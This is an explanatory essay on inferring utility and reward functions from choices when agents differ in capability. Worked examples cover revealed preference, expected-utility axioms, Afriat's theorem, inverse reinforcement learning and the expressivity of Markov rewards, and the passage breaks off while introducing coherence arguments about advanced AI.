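# Inferring utility functions from behaviour when agents differ in intelligence: the problem of systematic errors

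## Policies, utility functions and capability

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and inferring one from behaviour means working backwards from an agent's choices to its preferences. Economists do this with shoppers and investors, and AI researchers do it with people whose preferences a machine is supposed to serve. The inference can be difficult even in ordinary cases. Suppose Mira's canteen offers kulfi or a biscuit for dessert. Kulfi is an Indian ice cream, and Mira loves ice cream, but she does not know the word and thinks kulfi is a kind of pickle. She picks the biscuit on each of two hundred working days. Does her behaviour show that she does not want kulfi?

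A diner who will probably choose a biscuit over kulfi at lunch tomorrow prefers the biscuit in one sense. In another sense she wants kulfi very much, because she would ask for it if somebody gave her a spoonful. The economist Harsanyi distinguishes these senses in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. A person's actual preferences are the ones her choices and statements indicate. Her informed preferences are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Where the two conflict, the actual preference is mistaken. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when A would cure him and B would do next to nothing. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A.

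Some economists and philosophers would not accept the second sense. They hold revealed preference theory, which Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* sums up as the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. On that view, Mira's record leaves nothing out. Beck rejects the theory, and one of the two standard objections he discusses is the "argument from belief", which says that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so very different preferences can produce the same pattern of choice. Mira may have chosen biscuits two hundred times because she dislikes kulfi, or because she does not realise that it is something she would love under another name. She could find out which by asking herself what she thinks kulfi is, but the observer cannot. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2015) mentions introspection as one kind of evidence that an agent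 has, and an onlooker lacks, about how the agent perceives a decision.

### Options, outcomes and utilities

An option is what the agent is offered, as described to the agent, and an outcome is what that option actually leads to. Mira's option is "kulfi" and the outcome is ice cream. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice, or its probabilities of choosing, in every situation it can face. For example, part of Mira's policy is "take the biscuit when the alternative is kulfi", which doesn't include her reasons for taking it.

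A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. The word "expected" is there because an option may lead to several outcomes. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent chooses A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, she either gets wet in the rain (utility 0) or walks dry and unburdened in the sun (utility 10). Taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities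 are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it.

So a ranking of outcomes is not enough, because the sizes of the gaps between them also matter. With the first set of numbers, the gap between wet and burdened is the same as the gap between burdened and free, so the walker takes her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. With the second set, the gap between burdened and free is twice as large as the gap between wet and burdened, so she takes it only when the chance is above two thirds.

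The unit and the zero point, however, make no difference. If we double every number in the first set and add 3, the two options come out at 13 and 11, and the same option is still preferred. In general, replacing U by aU + b, for any positive a and any b, changes no choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. Choices therefore fix a utility function only up to scale and zero point. If we know only each person's own preferences, "Mira gets more utility than her colleague" has no clear meaning, because nothing ties the two scales together. We can still meaningfully ask which of two policies does better on the same function, and the argument about intelligence relies only on that comparison.

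The function also doesn't have to exist in the agent's head. *Utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent with utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. This agent prefers a sure vanilla (5) to an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4), but prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to the sure vanilla. It would make the same choices if chocolate were worth 8.1. A few choices therefore narrow down the numbers without determining them, and the agent may well not represent any such numbers.

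### Rewards, planners and capability levels

Much of the work on inference concerns agents that act repeatedly and whose choices affect the options they have next. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function is a utility function that assigns a number to each step, based on the state or on the state and action. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it.

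Suppose Mira has found out what kulfi is. She is either at the office, where there are biscuits, or at an ice-cream parlour across town. In each state, she can stay or walk to the other place.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Stay | Office | 1 |
| Office | Walk | Parlour | 0 |
| Parlour | Stay | Parlour | 3 |
| Parlour | Walk | Office | 0 |

The transitions here are certain, which keeps the arithmetic short, and γ is 0.9. Staying at the office for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Walking to the parlour and staying there gives a reward of 0 at the first step and 3 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the best policy is to walk. But a person who looks only one step ahead compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 0 and stays at her desk. Looking two steps ahead is enough to make her walk, since 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 1 + 0.9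 × 1 = 1.9. Two people can therefore agree on every reward and still follow different policies, one worth 27 and the other 10.

These two people differ in their planners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The model represents a person as a pair (p, R), where p contains all of her rationality and biases. An observer wants to infer R but can see at most π. False beliefs are also part of the planner. At the canteen counter, Mira's foresight was fine, but her planner used an incorrect table in which "kulfi" led to a pickle.

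A planner can be better or worse by degrees. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people by altering one part of a perfectly rational agent's calculation at a time, with a parameter controlling the size of each alteration. One parameter is the horizon h, the number of steps that the person looks ahead. The planner approaches full rationality as h grows. Another is the β of Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). Suppose Mira is at the office and will act perfectly from the next step on. Walking now is worth 27, and staying one more step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. With β at 0 she is equally likely to walk or stay, with β at 1 she walks about 85% of the time, and with β at 3 about 99%. Chan and colleagues also altered beliefs. Their optimism parameter inflates the person's estimated probability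 of good results when it is positive and of bad results when it is negative, so the rational setting is zero.

An agent's capability level is the value, on its own utility function, of the policy its planner produces. Many writers call this "intelligence". The level depends on the task, because a short horizon does no harm when the best action also gives the highest immediate reward. Chan and colleagues accordingly count a planner as irrational if it falls short of the best policy for at least one reward function, so an irrational planner can still be optimal for others. Nobody can determine an agent's capability level without already knowing R. If the parlour gave a reward of 0.5 a step instead of 3, staying at the desk, which looked short-sighted, would be the best thing Mira could do.

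Chan and colleagues give an example from simulated driving. A rational driver in their scenario behaves the same way whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to pass on the right to make quick progress, while one who cares less merges and stays in lane. Because the rational drivers share one policy and the short-sighted drivers have two, a rational and a short-sighted driver with the same preference must drive differently for at least one of the two preferences. The rational drivers also show that different preferences can produce the same policy.

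The disputed claim, which came up in an online discussion in April 2025, is that methods for converting policies into utility functions assume the agent makes no systematic errors, and that this assumption seems incompatible with varying the agent's intelligence level. A systematic error is, roughly, a misjudgement that repeatedly errs in the same direction, as Mira's did, so watching her for another two hundred days would not help.

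### Why anyone wants the conversion

An agent's complete policy would be enough to predict everything it would do, but in practice observers have only a sample of its behaviour and want to know what it would do in other situations. A reward function helps because it is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than the policy is, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and it carries over to new surroundings. For prediction alone, recording a mistake as a preference often does no harm. A function that ranks kulfi below biscuits will correctly predict Mira's lunches as long as she doesn't know what kulfi is, but it will fail when the canteen changes the label to "ice cream".

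Judging welfare is more demanding. According to Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, economists traditionally observe people's choices "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality" and treat them as a guide to what makes people better off. To show how this can go wrong, they imagine a gambler who has seen a coin come up heads three times. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second because she thinks tails is due. If the coin is fair, the first bet pays $105 on average and the second $102.50, so her belief costs her an average of $2.50 per bet. Her choices can still be reconciled with full rationality by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that such an explanation is always available, but they think it is better economics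 to treat her choice as a mistake.

Harsanyi would replace actual preferences with informed ones throughout welfare economics and ethics. That works for Ron, who is wrong about a plain medical fact. It is harder to apply to Harsanyi's drug addict, who decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug and then keeps taking it. Harsanyi counts the considered decision as the real preference, at least if the man shows he means it, for instance by seeking medical help. In planner terms, this assigns the wish to quit to R and the relapse to p. But people may not divide up this way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, a critique of behavioural economists who try to remove errors from people's choices, rejects the model of a rational agent inside the person as psychologically and philosophically problematic. The objection is stronger in the addict's case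 than in Mira's, since Mira would admit her mistake after one spoonful.

AI researchers are mainly interested in machines that act on somebody's behalf. Such a machine could imitate the person it serves, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning a reward function is preferable when the machine has to outperform people, when it has to work in new environments, and when people need to be able to interpret what it is doing. Mistakes matter most in the first case. A machine that copies Mira's policy brings her a biscuit. So does a machine that infers her utility function on the assumption that she knows what she is choosing, even if the machine has accurate information about what kulfi is. That information doesn't help her, because the utility function it inferred reflects her ignorance.

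The last use is to reason about what an agent would do if it were smarter. The procedure is to keep the reward function R, replace the planner p with a better planner p′, and work out p′(R). Harsanyi's informed preferences address a similar question, since they are the preferences of a person who has the facts and makes full use of them. Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe them directly. The procedure works only if R is free of the old planner's errors. If the observer has put Mira's mistake into R, the better planner will avoid kulfi more skilfully than she did, but Mira herself will order it once she learns what the word means.

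## How a utility function is inferred from choices

To infer an agent's utility function R, an observer needs a rule that turns each choice into a claim about what the agent finds better. Decision theorists have developed such rules for gambles and bets, economists for purchases, and computer scientists for long sequences of actions. Every one of these rules assumes at some step that the option the agent chose is better by her own utility function, so if she chose by mistake, the inferred function can be wrong.

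### Gambles with known chances

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who chooses among lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome with a stated probability, and a sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences among any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
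- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any p above 0. (Here p is a probability and not a planner.)

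In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point.

The proof also shows how to measure u. Suppose Mira, who now understands every option on offer, can receive an ice cream, a small sum of cash, or nothing. She ranks ice cream first and nothing last, so the observer sets u(ice cream) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. Any two numbers would do, as long as ice cream gets the larger one. The observer then offers her a choice between the cash for certain and a gamble that gives ice cream with probability p and nothing otherwise. When p is 0.9 she takes the gamble, and when p is 0.3 she takes the cash. The observer adjusts p until she is indifferent,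 which happens at 0.6. The gamble then has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and because she is indifferent between it and the cash, u(cash) = 0.6.

The observer can use these numbers to predict choices that Mira hasn't yet made. Suppose she must choose between a gamble that gives ice cream or cash with equal probability and one that gives a 0.7 chance of ice cream and otherwise nothing. Independence lets the observer replace the cash in the first gamble with the 0.6 chance of ice cream that Mira finds equally good. The first gamble is then equivalent to a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of ice cream, so she should take it. Any gamble over the three prizes reduces in the same way to a chance of ice cream, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

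When the observer records Mira's switching point of 0.6 as u(cash), the observer treats the option she chose as the better one. The axioms are about lotteries over outcomes, but an experimenter can only offer her options with descriptions attached. Her choices between these options match her preferences over the lotteries if she knows what each description leads to and takes the stated probabilities at face value. If she treated every stated chance of ice cream as ten percentage points lower than it was, she would switch at 0.7, and the observer would record u(cash) = 0.7. The observer could not detect the error from that one measurement.

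### Bets on events with unknown chances

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells the agent the probabilities, so she has to rely on her own estimates. The argument from belief rests on this difficulty. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) shows how to recover both beliefs and utilities from choices.

Savage describes the world as a set of states. Exactly one of them is true, but the agent doesn't know which. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, leads to getting wet in the states where it rains and to staying dry without having to carry it in the others. The observer sees only which acts the agent prefers.

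An observer can infer Mira's beliefs from her choices between bets with the same prize. If she prefers "ice cream if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "ice cream if it stays dry, otherwise nothing", she thinks rain is more likely than not. The observer can measure her probability of rain using a draw with ten tickets. If she finds each ticket equally good to bet on, each has probability 0.1 for her. If she finds a bet on rain as good as a bet on any six tickets together, her probability of rain is 0.6. The observer can then measure utilities as before, by finding how many tickets must win ice cream for Mira to like the bet as much as the cash.

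Savage's axioms are what make these comparisons fit together. Preferences among acts must be complete and transitive. Under the "sure-thing principle", if two acts have the same consequences whenever it rains, the agent's choice between them depends only on what they do when it's dry. Her ranking of consequences must be the same whatever event has happened, and her ranking of events as things to bet on must be the same whatever the prize. She must not be indifferent between everything, and the states must be finely divisible, so that there are always small enough events to measure with. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms acts as if she maximises expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function, up to scale and zero point. (When there are infinitely many consequences, the theorem needs one more axiom.)

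The uniqueness depends on an assumption that choices cannot confirm, which is that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose Mira is indifferent between winning an ice cream if tomorrow is sunny and winning one if it is rainy. Savage's method gives each kind of weather a probability of 0.5. But she might believe that sun has a probability of only 1/3 and get twice as much utility from everything when the sun is out. Then the sunny bet is worth 1/3 × 2 and the rainy bet is worth 2/3 × 1, which are equal. In general, if P gives the probabilities that Savage's method returns and Q is any other set that gives positive probability to the same states, then

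P(s) · u(x) = Q(s) · [P(s)/Q(s)] · u(x)

for every state s and consequence x. An agent with beliefs Q and the state-dependent utilities P(s)/Q(s) · u(x) therefore makes exactly the same choices as one with beliefs P and utilities u. The axioms do exclude uneven cases. If Mira had the same beliefs but sunshine doubled the utility of ice cream and not of cash, she would still be indifferent between the two bets when the prize was ice cream, but she would prefer to bet on rain when it was cash, so her ranking of events would change with the prize. But if sunshine doubles the utility of everything, no bet will reveal it.

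Savage's method handles Mira's original mistake better than the previous one. The observer can ask her to choose between "cash if kulfi is a pickle" and "cash if kulfi is an ice cream". She picks the first, which shows what she believes, so the observer no longer takes her refusal of kulfi as evidence that she prefers biscuits to ice cream. This works only if the observer includes a state in which kulfi is a pickle, despite knowing that it isn't one. An observer who instead treats kulfi as an act that gives ice cream in every state will still conclude that she prefers biscuits.

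False beliefs are only one part of the planner. In Savage's theory, "chosen" means "better in expectation by her own probabilities", which still assumes that she calculates the expectation correctly. The short-sighted Mira who stays at her desk knows exactly where the walk would take her. She has no false belief to recover, so the observer can explain her choice only by her tastes.

### Purchases at known prices

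Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists start from what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket was cheaper, she likes the first strictly more, because she could have bought the second and spent the change on something extra.

The second half of that rule assumes that more is better. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that nothing can be inferred without some such assumption, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every possible record of purchases.

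The table gives two weeks of shopping by Mira and her colleague Jonas. The last column is what the same person's basket from the other week would have cost at this week's prices.

| Shopper | Week | Price of an ice cream | Price of a biscuit | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 ice cream, 4 biscuits | 6 | 5 |
| Mira | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 ice creams, 1 biscuit | 4 | 9 |
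| Jonas | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 ice cream, 4 biscuits | 6 | 5 |
| Jonas | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 biscuits | 10 | 9 |

In week 1 Mira spent 6 when the basket she bought in week 2 would have cost 5, so she prefers the first basket to the second. In week 2 she spent 4 and the first basket would have cost 9, so her second purchase doesn't contradict the first. Jonas also spent more in week 1 than his week 2 basket would have cost. But in week 2 he spent 10 on biscuits when his first basket would have cost 9. He seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function in which more is better can fit both purchases.

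With more than two purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every chain in which each basket is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. Anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is better obviously satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967: if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

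Afriat's theorem also gives a way to build the function. The observer looks for a utility level u and a positive weight λ for each week, such that for any two weeks s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at week t's prices).

For Mira, both weights can be 1, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. The two conditions then read 0 ≤ 1 + (5 − 6) and 1 ≤ 0 + (9 − 4), and both hold. A basket of i ice creams and b biscuits gets the utility

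U(i, b) = the smaller of 2i + b − 5 and i + 2b − 4.

What Mira bought in week 1 scores 1, and nothing she could have bought for 6 that week scores higher. Nothing she could have bought for 4 in week 2 scores above 0. For Jonas, the conditions would require each basket to have a lower utility than the other, so no utilities can satisfy them.

An observer learns less from purchases than from choices between gambles. Mira's purchases fix the order of her two baskets but not the size of the gap between them. With the weights at 1, any value of u₁ from 1 to 5 would fit equally well. The method also treats choice as preference from the first step, since it counts every basket that she could afford and didn't buy as one that she considered and liked no more than the one she bought. But a shopper who never noticed the other basket, or who misread its label, leaves the same record as one who turned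 it down.

Economists allow for imperfect shoppers. Dziewulski and colleagues discuss Afriat's 1973 approach, which measures how much money a shopper must be wasting for the record to make sense. The observer counts a basket as passed over only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent. With any fraction below 0.9, Jonas's first basket no longer counts as passed over when he made his second purchase, and the contradiction disappears. A consistent shopper who wasted about a tenth of his money might therefore leave the same record.

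### Sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms infer a reward function from behaviour in a Markov decision process. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and sees either the agent's whole policy or a sample of the paths it takes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so.

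Their condition uses a basic fact about Markov decision processes. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whatever action the policy takes in each state. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, R for the list of rewards and V for the list of values of the policy, one entry per state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the next state matters, and the policy is optimal exactly when P_{a₁}V is at least as large as P_aV in every state, for every other action a. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement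 Learning* follows this route. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Mira has two unknown rewards, r_O for being at the office and r_P for being at the parlour. The observer sees her walk to the parlour and stay there. If she follows this policy and γ is 0.9, being at the parlour is worth 10r_P and being at the office is worth r_O + 9r_P. In either place, she chooses whether to be at the parlour or the office next, so her policy is optimal exactly when 10r_P ≥ r_O + 9r_P, which simplifies to r_P ≥ r_O. The observer has learned only that the parlour is at least as rewarding as the office.

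The rewards that pass this test make up the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model, in this case optimality. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) stresses that the set usually has many members even when the observer knows the policy exactly, so watching for longer doesn't reduce it to one.

The zero reward is always in the set, because if R is 0 everywhere, both sides of every comparison are 0 and the condition holds. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every other policy optimal as well. A reward of 7 in every state does the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) restricts the set to rewards that are never negative and add up to 1. This fixes the scale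 and excludes the zero reward, but still allows the reward that is equal in every state.

To return a single function, the observer needs a rule for choosing among those that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell's rule, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, limits their size, and subtracts a penalty for large ones. Suppose the limit for Mira is 3. Her margin is r_P − r_O in each of the two states, so the rule maximises 2(r_P − r_O) − λ(|r_P| + |r_O|), where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The answer is 3 for the parlour and −3 for the office if λ is below 2, and zero for both if λ is above 2. In the first case, the implication that Mira dislikes the office as much as she likes the parlour comes from the rule, since nothing she did suggests it.

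Rewards can also depend on the action, as they did in the earlier table of Mira's rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe for the whole feasible set in this case, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting instead, it becomes

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · (average V of the next state) − A(s, a).

The observer may pick any value V for each state and any penalty A of zero or more for each action the agent doesn't take. A is 0 for actions the agent does take. If V is 27 for the office and 30 for the parlour, and the penalties are 1.7 for staying at the office and 5.7 for leaving the parlour, the recipe gives Mira's true rewards: 1 for staying at the office, 3 for staying at the parlour and 0 for walking. If every V and A is 0, every reward is 0.

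The true reward is sure to be in the feasible set only if the behavioural model is right. The short-sighted Mira, who looks only one step (an hour) ahead, stays at the office if she is there and at the parlour if she is there. Suppose the observer knows that walking has reward 0 and wants to infer the rewards for staying, s_O and s_P. Staying at the office for ever is worth 10s_O, and walking to the parlour and staying there is worth 9s_P, so if her policy is optimal, s_O must be at least 0.9s_P. The observer concludes that an hour at the parlour is at most about 1.11 times as good for her as an hour at the office. The observer has mistaken her short horizon for a mild taste for ice cream, and because the true ratio is 3, her real reward function isn't in the feasible set.

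The inequality itself assumes that the chosen option is the better one, and a different behavioural model would give a different inequality. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model. Most use a simple model of noisy optimality, such as Boltzmann rationality. Real behaviour is far more complicated, so Skalse and Abate worry that these models may lead to systematically wrong inferences about real people.

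Dynamic discrete choice, a method used in economics, is closely related to IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice assume that apparently random choices are responses to things the observer can't see. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. If many of those travellers had avoided a road because they wrongly thought it was slow, a utility function fitted on the assumption that they knew the travel times could wrongly include a dislike of the road.

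### Contradictory choices and consistent mistakes

Three of the methods let an observer reject a record of choices as inconsistent. If an agent prefers ice cream to cash, cash to a biscuit and a biscuit to ice cream, its preferences violate transitivity, and the calibration can't begin because there is no best outcome. Savage's axioms also rule out this cycle, and Jonas's shopping violates GARP. Basic IRL has no such test because a constant reward fits any policy.

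Somebody who makes the same mistake every time can easily pass these tests. Suppose Mira still thinks that kulfi is a pickle and shops for ten weeks in a store that sells only kulfi and biscuits. She spends all her money on biscuits, whatever the prices. Her record satisfies GARP. A utility function equal to the number of biscuits plus a tenth of the number of kulfis explains every purchase, provided a kulfi never costs less than a tenth of the price of a biscuit. Her record shows no waste on Afriat's measure, so she scores better than Jonas, even though she has gone ten weeks without the food she would have enjoyed most.

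An observer can catch some repeated mistakes by specifying in advance what counts as better. Dziewulski and colleagues report a version of GARP, due to Nishimura, Ok and Quah, for utility functions that must respect a given ordering of the options. For gambles, the ordering might always rank a higher chance of a better prize above a lower chance of it. Somebody who regularly takes a 40% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $10 fails that test, however consistent she is. But the observer can apply the test only because everyone agrees that more money is better. To catch Mira's mistake in the same way, the observer would already have to know that she likes kulfi more than biscuits, which is what he was trying to infer from her purchases.

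A change of label might also reveal her mistake. On Monday the canteen offers "kulfi" and she takes the biscuit. On Tuesday it calls the same dessert "ice cream" and she chooses it over the biscuit. An observer who records outcomes sees a contradiction, but one who records the words on the menu sees two different goods. Even the first observer can't tell which choice was the mistake, because somebody who dislikes kulfi and expected vanilla on Tuesday would have made the same two choices.

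## Does every policy maximise some utility function?

In the online discussion of April 2025, one participant claimed that anything that outputs decisions has a utility function. This claim is common, and it is true if the function's domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to, is detailed enough.

### A function built to fit

Every policy that picks one action in each state maximises some reward function. One such function gives 1 to every state-action pair that agrees with the policy and 0 to every other pair. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at each step, which is the most any agent can get. For the short-sighted Mira, who stays wherever she is, this function gives 1 to staying and 0 to walking.

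Some policies depend on more than the current state. Mira might take a biscuit only if she didn't have one yesterday. The function must then assign numbers to histories, meaning everything that has happened so far together with the next action. If the agent can end the process, departing from the policy could earn more in total than following it. Suppose Jonas's policy is to go home straight away, which earns him 1 and nothing afterwards. If he stays, he gets 0 for that step but could then earn 1 at each of several later steps by following his policy from there on. To prevent this, the function can give 0 for every step after he first departs from the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses a similar construction, with a reward of 1 as long as the history belongs to a chosen set, to argue that if any histories of good behaviour exist, some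 reward function makes an AI system stick to them.

A utility function fits less closely when the agent randomises. If Mira tosses a coin to choose between two desserts, any utility function she maximises must rate both equally, so always choosing the same one would maximise it too. Armstrong and Mindermann count a utility function constructed to fit the behaviour among their degenerate explanations of it.

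### Rewards that depend only on the state

Now suppose the reward can depend only on where Mira is, and her policy is "always switch", so she moves between the parlour and the office every hour. If an hour at the parlour is worth 3, an hour at the office is worth 1, and γ is 0.9, staying at the parlour for ever is worth 30. Switching every hour, starting from the parlour, is worth (3 + 0.9 × 1)/(1 − 0.81), or about 20.5. If the office is the better place, she should stay there instead.

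"Always switch" is optimal if and only if both states have the same reward. Under Ng and Russell's condition, walking away from the office is optimal only if the parlour's value is at least as high as the office's, and walking away from the parlour is optimal only if the office's value is at least as high as the parlour's. Both states must therefore have the same value V. Each state's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the next state, so both rewards are V − 0.9V = 0.1V.

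The same argument works for "always stay", which is what the short-sighted Mira does. Mira has four possible policies that pick one action in each state. Two of them each take her to one place and keep her there, which maximises a reward that favours that place. "Always switch" and "always stay" maximise only a constant reward, which every policy maximises.

If the reward can also depend on the action, the problem disappears. A reward of 1 for walking and 0 for staying makes "always switch" optimal. This reward is plausible, since Mira may enjoy the walk.

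A similar move makes Mira's choices fit a utility function even if her preferences are circular, so that she prefers ice cream to cash, cash to a biscuit and a biscuit to ice cream. The observer could treat "a biscuit when the alternative was ice cream" as a different outcome from "a biscuit when the alternative was cash". There are then six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one choice, so it is easy to assign utilities that match her choices. An observer who divides outcomes this finely can never find a contradiction in anyone's choices.

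### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A reward function is "Markov" if it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what a designer can convey to an agent with such a function. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse
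- a partial ordering of policies, from better to worse
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. A reward function expresses one of the first two kinds if the policies' values from the starting state match the set or ordering, and the third if the trajectories' total discounted rewards match the ordering. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but not all of them.

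One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose Mira can have ice cream or a biscuit on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she wants a different dessert each day but doesn't mind the order. A Markov reward can depend only on the day and that day's dessert. Together, her two acceptable plans include each dessert once on each day. So do the two unacceptable plans, which are ice cream twice and a biscuit twice. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable plans can't both be better than both of the others. The difficulty goes away if the reward can also depend on the previous day's dessert.

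The task "always move in the same direction" has a similar problem on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes those four better than every other policy.

Another example, with only one acceptable policy, seems to conflict with the built-to-fit function. The agent starts in the left-hand state, where the acceptable policy takes action 2. In the right-hand state, the policy takes action 1. But an agent that takes action 2 on the left never reaches the right. A policy that differs only on the right has the same value from the start, so any reward that makes the acceptable policy optimal makes this one optimal too. The built-to-fit function still makes the acceptable policy optimal, but it can't make it the only optimal policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies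 as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. On that reading the example is harmless, because the two policies produce the same outcomes. Mira's wish for variety is a more serious case, since her four plans all lead to different lunches.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. They tested each set with a linear program, which also returns a suitable reward function if one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This matters to an observer who wants a reward function to use in new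 environments.

More elaborate formats can express objectives that a single Markov reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For Mira, one reward could count ice creams and another biscuits, with at least one of each required. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-state environment with an ordering of policies that no Markov reward can produce. A reward machine, whose rewards can depend on a memory of earlier events, can produce this ordering. So can linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events, although Markov rewards can produce some other orderings that it cannot.

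### Is the claim empty?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the built-to-fit function to attack a common argument about advanced AI, known as a coherence argument. It starts from circular preferences like Mira's. If she will pay a penny to swap a biscuit for cash, another to swap the cash for ice cream, and a third to swap the ice cream for a biscuit, a trader can leave her with the biscuit she started with and three pennies fewer. A very intelligent agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should look as if it maximises expected utility, and many people concluded that it would pursue goals.

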